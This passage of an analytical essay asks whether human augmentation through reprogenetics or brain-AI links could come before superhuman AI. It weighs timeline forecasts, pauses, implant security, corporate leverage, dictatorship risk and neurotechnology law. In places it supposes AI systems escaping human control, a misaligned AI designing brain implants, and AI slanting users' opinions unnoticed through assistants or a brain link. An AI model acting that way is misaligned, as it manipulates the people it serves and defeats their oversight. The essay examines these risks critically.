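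The forecasting site Metaculus has two questions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The one with easier criteria, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires a single AI that can pass a varied set of tests, not a collection of specialised programs. The harder one also requires physical skills, such as assembling a model car. In February, Metaculus users expected an AI to meet the harder criteria in April 2033, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. By late July, the forecast in Metaculus's own list of questions was October 2032.

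| Forecast (2026) | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated Coder | mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| AI Futures Project, August | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
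| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Whether augmentation would come too late depends heavily on which forecasters to believe. If the November forecasts are right, no route to augmentation is anywhere near fast enough. The expert panel's figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), which would give a well-funded reprogenetics programme a slightly better than even chance of producing adults first.

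The November forecasts rest mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in the most aggressive version of their model.

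Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Ramez Naam, a sceptic about fast timelines, reaches a very different conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that AI at OpenAI and Google completes much shorter pieces of real work than the fast forecasts imply. He adds that at OpenAI, the length of task AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, the only company METR studied, so his findings don't directly contradict METR's.

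The later dates have a weakness too. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though an error over 18 months doesn't show how far off a forecast for 2050 is. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

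The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This estimate seems sensible, because the evidence points strongly in one direction but comes mostly from one company. By 19 November the defence press was also covering the possibility, with Croxton (2026) reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

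Zvi also distinguishes these milestones from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He thinks people could pass that point in 2027 but probably won't. Lifland, whose median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, is very worried that people might lose control within 3 to 12 months. Augmentation has to arrive before the point of no return. If the first superhuman AI researchers reliably obeyed people for twenty years, biologists could still use that time to work on it.

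### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen responds to the objection that augmentation would arrive too late by arguing that nobody should be very confident of short timelines, such as a more than 80% chance of AGI within 15 years. He thinks today's AI got most of its abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and that it remains much worse than people at learning from few examples and forming useful new concepts. He also expects automated programming to do little for the most important research, which depends on ideas. METR's report seems to conflict with this last point, since it found faster progress overall and no significant bottleneck ahead. But it measured that progress with benchmark scores, which may reveal little about an AI's ability to form new concepts.

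He argues that speeding up augmentation is valuable even if it will probably arrive too late. Suppose superhuman AI, if it has not already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.95^*n*, which is about 13% after 40 years and 8% after 50. If augmentation took 40 years instead of 50, the chance that it came first would therefore be about 5 percentage points higher.

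| Yearly chance of superhuman AI | Not here after 50 years | Not here after 40 years | Gain from ten years | Not here after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36.4% | 44.6% | 8.2 points | 60.3% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 points | 27.7% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 point | 7.2% |
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.4% |

The gain equals the chance that superhuman AI arrives between year 40 and year 50. At 20% a year, the gain is almost zero, because AI would almost certainly have arrived long before year 40. The last column shows how much depends on Benson-Tilsen's shortest estimate of 25 years. At 5% a year, a 25-year programme would be more than three times as likely to finish in time as a 50-year one.

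But many forecasters no longer believe the yearly chance of superhuman AI is constant. A forecaster might think there is a 70% chance of it within five years, but that if it doesn't come by then, the present approach has stalled and the chance falls to 2% a year. On her view, bringing augmentation forward from 50 years to 40 raises the chance that it arrives before superhuman AI by 2.7 percentage points. The gain is smaller for someone who expects a steady 10% a year, even though she is much more worried about the next five years. Very short timelines therefore weaken the case for augmentation less when forecasters seriously doubt that superhuman AI will soon follow if it doesn't arrive by the expected date.

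These figures also overstate the benefit, because augmentation could arrive first and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. If augmented people had one chance in three of making AI safe, the 5.2 points would become 1.7. If augmentation made the danger worse, arriving earlier could do harm.

A commenter on *New cause area* thought working directly on alignment was more practical than creating smarter people who might later solve it. Benson-Tilsen replies that a newcomer might be the third person working on augmentation but the three-thousandth working on AI safety. That is a good reason to expect her to make more difference in augmentation, but one more person would not bring it forward by ten years. The calculation is therefore a better argument for a large programme than for any individual's choice of career.

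### How long a pause would have to be

A pause in AI development would make faster augmentation more valuable. Suppose governments halted AI completely for 20 years, starting now, and the yearly risk then returned to 5%. A programme that took 50 years would face only 30 years of risk and have a 21% chance of finishing first. One that took 40 years would have a 36% chance, so finishing ten years sooner would add 14 percentage points, compared with 5 without a pause. If some AI development continued during the pause, leaving a 1% risk each year, it would still add about 12. In this model, each year of a complete pause raises the chance of finishing first by the same amount as completing the programme a year sooner, because both remove one year of risk.

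To be sure of holding AI back until the first reprogenetic children were 20, a pause would have to last about 25 years. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 lasted two weeks. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement, but even a twenty-year agreement would end while the first children were still at school. A twenty-year pause would be more useful for implants, if the hardware really could be ready by 2038.

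Benson-Tilsen questions the point of a pause that nobody uses to find a lasting solution, comparing it to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull. Augmentation is one possible solution, and the long delay before it works is a reason to start on it early in a pause, or before one.

### Letting AI deliver the merge

AI might speed up neuroscience enough for augmentation to catch up. The same commenter on *New cause area* suggested first building a safe, aligned superintelligence and then using it to develop augmentation much faster than people could.

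Relying on a superhuman AI to design the implant that would let people control superhuman AI is circular as a safety plan. If the AI is aligned, people have got past the danger without the implant. If it isn't, they would be letting a misaligned AI design a device for their brains. If they can't tell which, they still face the problem the merge was supposed to solve, and no one has merged yet. The plan makes more sense for people like Kurzweil who want the merge for its own sake, since an aligned superintelligence could give it to them later.

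A weaker AI would avoid the circle if it could help neuroscientists without being able to escape human control. Implants already rely on neural networks to interpret brain signals. But faster research doesn't shorten every step. If AI made the laboratory work for reprogenetics ten times as fast, a ten-year project would take one year, but the children would still need 20 years to grow up. Implants would still need long trials in people. Developers can train and test a new AI model within months, so the same AI would probably speed up progress toward superhuman AI more than progress toward augmentation.

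The period in which AI is strong enough to help but not yet dangerous might also be very short. Lifland and colleagues think AI could go from taking over AI research to outperforming top experts at nearly everything during 2027. Biologists could hardly complete a large brain implant trial in that time.

The best version of the plan would combine weaker AI with a pause. Governments would stop AI development at a level they could control and use the existing systems for biology, much as Yudkowsky wanted to exempt biology-only AI from his shutdown. This plan isn't circular, but it works only if somebody correctly judges how strong an AI can safely be, and if an AI of that strength can do the biology. If it can't, the biologists would presumably ask for a slightly stronger model, and a government that had spent ten years and several billion dollars on the project would find it hard to refuse.

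## Who would control the link to the brain

Even if the merge happened in time, people could end up taking orders. An AI could use the link that lets people send it instructions and receive its ideas to influence them. So could the company that runs the AI, an attacker who broke into it, or a government with power over the company. In 2017 the Morningside Group, 27 neuroscientists, engineers, doctors and ethicists, warned that brain interfaces could offer "corporations, hackers, governments or anyone else new ways to exploit and manipulate people", as Futurism's *Brain Hacking* reported.

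The harm someone could do by controlling a brain implant depends mainly on whether it writes to the brain or only reads from it. T15's speech implant only reads. Someone who took control of it could record what he tried to say, make his synthetic voice say things he didn't intend, or silence him, but could not change what he wanted to say. Devices that write to the brain today are mostly medical stimulators for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. They can alter a patient's mood as a side effect, but they can't put a particular idea in the patient's mind.

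### Attackers

In 2008 American researchers showed in a laboratory that an outsider could change the settings of an implanted heart defibrillator by radio. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers to fix a security flaw. The agency knew of no attacks that had harmed a patient.

Devices that only read brain signals can also reveal secrets. In a 2012 study, volunteers wearing cheap headsets looked at a series of images. The researchers used involuntary signs of recognition in the volunteers' brain signals to improve guesses about private facts, such as where they banked. The guesses were still far from certain, and the method works only on someone who is looking at the attacker's images.

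A manufacturer that can update implants remotely can repair a flaw within hours, but anyone who takes over its update system can reach every user at once. Requiring a clinic visit for updates makes an attack on all users much harder, but leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer. Clinic visits seem better for a stimulator whose software rarely changes, but they would hardly work for a merge, because the AI would run on remote computers and its developers would change it every few months. The attacker might also be an AI, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

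### Companies

Second Sight, a Californian company, made a retinal implant that gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of sight. The company ran short of money and stopped supporting the implant around 2020. In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that users were struggling to get repairs, and that some had implants in their eyes that no longer worked. Curtis's *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* cites a 2022 report in Nature about patients with brain implants from other companies that had closed or withdrawn support.

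An implant company can use its customers' dependence to raise prices. Suppose that switching to a rival's implant requires $40,000 of surgery. Spread over ten years, this comes to about $333 a month, so the company could raise its subscription by nearly that much before a user would save money by switching. It could charge even more if she was afraid of the operation. A merged person who couldn't pay would lose part of her thinking, which might make it harder for her to find a cheaper supplier.

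A free service funded by advertising might be worse. In *BCI*, AE Studio, a software company that works on brain interfaces, imagines a user of such a service having an intimate thought and immediately receiving an advertisement that exploits it. This would require only a device that reads brain activity, but with a device that writes to the brain, the company could create the desire directly, without an advertisement.

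Some of these problems have ordinary remedies. A manufacturer could deposit its software and a repair fund with a trustee, who would release them if the manufacturer closed. It could also design the implant so that essential functions work without its servers. Neither would stop a prosperous company from slanting the AI's advice, and users would find that much harder to notice than a price rise.

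### Suggestions that feel like thoughts

With present devices, the AI's contribution appears on a screen, where the user can inspect it, but people still miss its influence. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that favoured one side. Their writing leaned towards that side, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many had not noticed the assistant's slant.

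Experiments on awake surgical patients suggest that people can recognise only some kinds of outside interference with their brains. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the motor cortex, patients' hands moved, but they said he had moved them. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, further back, and patients reported wanting to move. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, though their muscles had stayed still. There were only seven patients, and an urge to move a hand is much simpler than an opinion, but the experiment shows that a current can produce something a person experiences as her own intention. A merge that worked as Kurzweil hopes would have to make whole ideas feel like the user's own, so users would presumably lose the sense of outside interference that Penfield's patients had.

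A merged person could look for the AI's influence in her decisions. Suppose she chooses between two equally good suppliers 200 times with the AI connected and 200 times without it. If she picks the AI company's partner 60% of the time with the AI and 50% without it, the difference is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. To detect a slant of two percentage points, she would need about 5,000 decisions with the AI and 5,000 without it. One person could rarely collect that many, but a regulator could combine records from thousands of users.

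The comparison also requires her to be able to decide competently with the AI off. Doctors in the Netherlands faced a similar problem with a Parkinson's patient, in a case published in 2004. With his stimulator on he could move, but he became manic and ran up debts. With it off he was lucid but bedridden. They switched it off and asked him what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors could treat that choice as his own because he could still think clearly without the device. After years of merging, she might not be able to, and then nobody would know whether to follow the choice she made with the AI on or the one she made with it off.

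### Permanent dictatorship

Governments have already tried to use brain recordings against people, and a false reading can be dangerous if a court believes it. In 2008 an Indian court convicted Aditi Sharma of murder after a test of her brain's electrical activity supposedly showed she had direct knowledge of the crime. She was later released on bail pending an appeal. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled against using such techniques in criminal trials, according to Alegre's *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech*.

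Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, argued that better interfaces could make dictatorship permanent:

1. Dictatorships end when their own people overthrow them or foreign enemies defeat them.
2. Interfaces that read thoughts could expose hidden opponents, and interfaces that write to the brain could punish disloyal thoughts or prevent them.
3. Nuclear weapons deter foreign enemies.
4. So a dictatorship with both could last indefinitely, while democracies would still sometimes fail.
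5. So the world would gradually fill with dictatorships that never end.

A simple model illustrates the last step. Suppose every country starts free and has a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent dictatorship. About 37% would still be free after one century, and about 5% after three.

Rafferty put the existential risk over the next hundred years at about 1%. The estimate multiplies a 70% chance that suitable interfaces become widespread, a 30% chance that some government uses them to control its population, a 5% chance that such rule spreads worldwide, a 90% chance that it reaches everyone, and a 90% chance that it lasts. The product is 0.85%. Less cautious guesses gave 5.4%. For comparison, Rafferty used the economist Bryan Caplan's estimate of the risk of lasting global totalitarianism, which is equivalent to about 0.5% a century. The 5% figure for worldwide spread rests on little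 evidence, and if it were 0.5%, the total would fall below 0.1%.

The 70% figure rests partly on the assumption that these interfaces are easier to build than AGI. A commenter who had looked into the subject at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, expected AGI to come first because experiments on brains are difficult. The 2026 forecasts support this view. A dictator who already had superhuman AI could watch and police people without operating on their brains, so interfaces might add fairly little to his power.

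Reading the thoughts of unwilling people would also be hard, because today's decoders learn from cooperative volunteers. Another commenter suggested that people might learn to think about dissent in ways the device didn't punish. But if a government could dampen everyone's anger, it might not need to read thoughts to find out who was angry.

The same technology might also protect free countries. Soldiers could swear to defend the constitution while a device checked that they meant it. If national leaders could prove that they had no secret weapons or AI projects, treaties, including one to pause AI, would be much easier to enforce. In the model above, cutting the yearly chance of failure to 0.1% would leave 74% of countries free after three centuries. This is a serious reply to Rafferty, but rival governments would have to trust the same device, and officials would get used to compulsory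 inspections of their minds. A later government could extend the inspections to everyone else.

### A ruling minority

If only a few people have augmented minds, they may be able to dominate others without controlling their brains. Benson-Tilsen avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has access. Even if everyone eventually did, some people would get it first. In a country of 50 million adults where surgeons could implant a million people a year, the last people would wait 50 years. By then, the first recipients would have had decades to gain wealth and political office, and to influence the rules on who came next.

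How much this matters depends on what the early devices can do. A commenter on Rafferty's post cited a US military research programme in which headsets let analysts go through images ten times as fast with no loss of accuracy. An intelligence agency would value this, but it falls far short of the ability to govern a country. Early users' lead could keep growing, as in the fast-growth case for two augmented people. But if improvements levelled off, latecomers might do better, because early users take the greatest medical risks and can be stuck with obsolete implants, as Second Sight's customers were.

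Wide access would not prevent the monopoly Musk fears if everyone's implant relied on one company's AI. A wearable device connected to an AI on the user's own computer might therefore spread power more widely than a better implant that depended on a remote server.

### The adoption dilemma

People might also adopt a link that they would all rather do without. Suppose two barristers, Ines and Tom, compete for the same clients. An implant would let either of them do extra work worth 1 point without taking anything from anyone else. It would also let them take clients worth 3 points from a rival who had no implant. The surgery, the fees and the dependence on a company would subtract 2 points from the user's total.

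| | Tom stays as he is | Tom gets the implant |
|---|---|---|
| Ines stays as she is | Ines 0, Tom 0 | Ines −3, Tom +2 |
| Ines gets the implant | Ines +2, Tom −3 | Ines −1, Tom −1 |

Ines is 2 points better off with the implant whatever Tom does, and the same is true of Tom. If both follow their own interests, both get the implant, the clients stay where they were, and each ends up a point worse off than if neither had got one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

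Let *a* be the benefit that takes nothing from anyone else, *r* the benefit taken from rivals, and *c* the cost. The dilemma arises when *a* < *c* < *a* + *r*. If *a* is greater than *c*, the implant is worth having even when everyone has one. An implant that helped researchers cure diseases might have a large *a*, while one that mainly helped people win lawsuits, promotions or wars would have a large *r*. Advocates of merging who stress keeping up with other people are unintentionally describing *r*.

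Disapproval from clients could keep both barristers from getting implants. Suppose clients distrusted a barrister who was the only one with an implant, and that this lowered the barrister's payoff by 3 points, but they stopped minding once implants were common. Ines would then lose a point by getting an implant first, though she would still want one if Tom had one. If each believed that the other would hold back, both would, and a public promise might be enough to create that belief. With the payoffs in the original table, a promise would fail because each would gain by breaking it.

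A professional body could enforce a ban on implants among barristers because surgery leaves evidence, though discreet wearable devices would be harder to police. Countries have no such body above them to enforce a ban. The effects of implants are also hard to undo. If two barristers, Ines and Tom, later agreed to switch theirs off, they would already have had the surgery and might have lost some of their unaided skill.

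### The law in late 2026

Most existing law on neurotechnology concerns who may collect information from a brain. Much less of it concerns what anyone may send in.

The broadest statement is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its 194 member states adopted in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Its more than 100 recommendations address companies promoting products to people in their dreams, InfoCom's *Unesco* (2025) reported. It also warns of products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Because the Recommendation extends beyond medicine, it covers devices for healthy people and many of the dangers of an AI link, but each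 government decides what to do about them.

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later sued the American company Emotiv over recordings from one of its headsets. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to examine the headset. The amendment also requires technology to respect people's mental integrity. That requirement could cover a device that writes to the brain, but the case involved a headset that only records brain activity.

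Six US states have passed laws on neural data:

| State | Year passed | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Treats neural data as sensitive when companies use it to identify people |
| California | 2024 | Adds neural data to its consumer privacy law |
| Montana | 2025 | Requires express consent for several separate uses |
| Connecticut | 2025 | Requires consent unless the processing is reasonably necessary |
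| Vermont | 2026 | Adds neural data to sensitive data from 2028 |
| Delaware | 2026 | Requires consent and a necessary, proportionate use from 2027 |

These laws can protect a healthy person who wears a headset for work or games. But Colorado's definition, which Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* quotes, covers information produced by measuring the nervous system, so it would not cover a signal sent into the brain. Vermont's data law exempts government bodies, according to Mondaq's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*, so it does not address the danger that worried Rafferty.

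Vermont has passed Act 101, which recognises neurological rights and requires disclosure when health and human services use AI (Ungovr, *Vermont*). The House version (Vermont General Assembly, *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence*, 2026) referred to bypassing people's conscious decisions without their consent. This is much closer to the problem of merging humans with AI than rules about data are.

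Consent is a weak safeguard when users can't foresee what software will infer. ETV Bharat's *UNESCO Recognises Neural Data As Sensitive* (2026) gives the example of a headset whose recordings are used by one program to label the wearer distracted and by another to label her unsuitable for a job, though she may have agreed only to the recording. Delaware's law partly addresses this problem because it also covers inferences that reveal sensitive characteristics, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates*.

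Congress has not passed a law on neural data. The MIND Act, a bill three senators introduced in September 2025, covers implants and wearable devices, including those that can "read and write", according to Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025). Inside Privacy reports that the bill would mainly order the Federal Trade Commission to study the subject and the White House science office to issue guidance on federal agencies' use of the technology. For now, the main federal barrier to an enhancement implant is the FDA, which would have to approve it before a company could sell it. The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its stated purpose, and since 2023 it has also required security plans for connected devices. It has no general power to decide whose interests an AI connected to the implant should serve.

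A report by the UN Secretary-General, presented in October 2026, calls for a ban on coercive uses of neurotechnology and warns that governments could obtain data from consumer headsets, according to Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*. International law already treats freedom of thought, unlike privacy, as absolute, but Alegre points out that its legal meaning remains underdeveloped.

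The European Union's AI Act may come closest to governing an AI link to the brain. UOC's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) says that the Act was not designed for such devices. But the Act bans AI that uses techniques beyond a person's awareness to distort her behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The ban would apply to enhancement as well as medicine. It would be hard to enforce through complaints, because a user who mistook the AI's suggestion for her own idea would not know to complain. Inspectors would need the device's records of what it sent to her brain and the right to compare them with other users' records.
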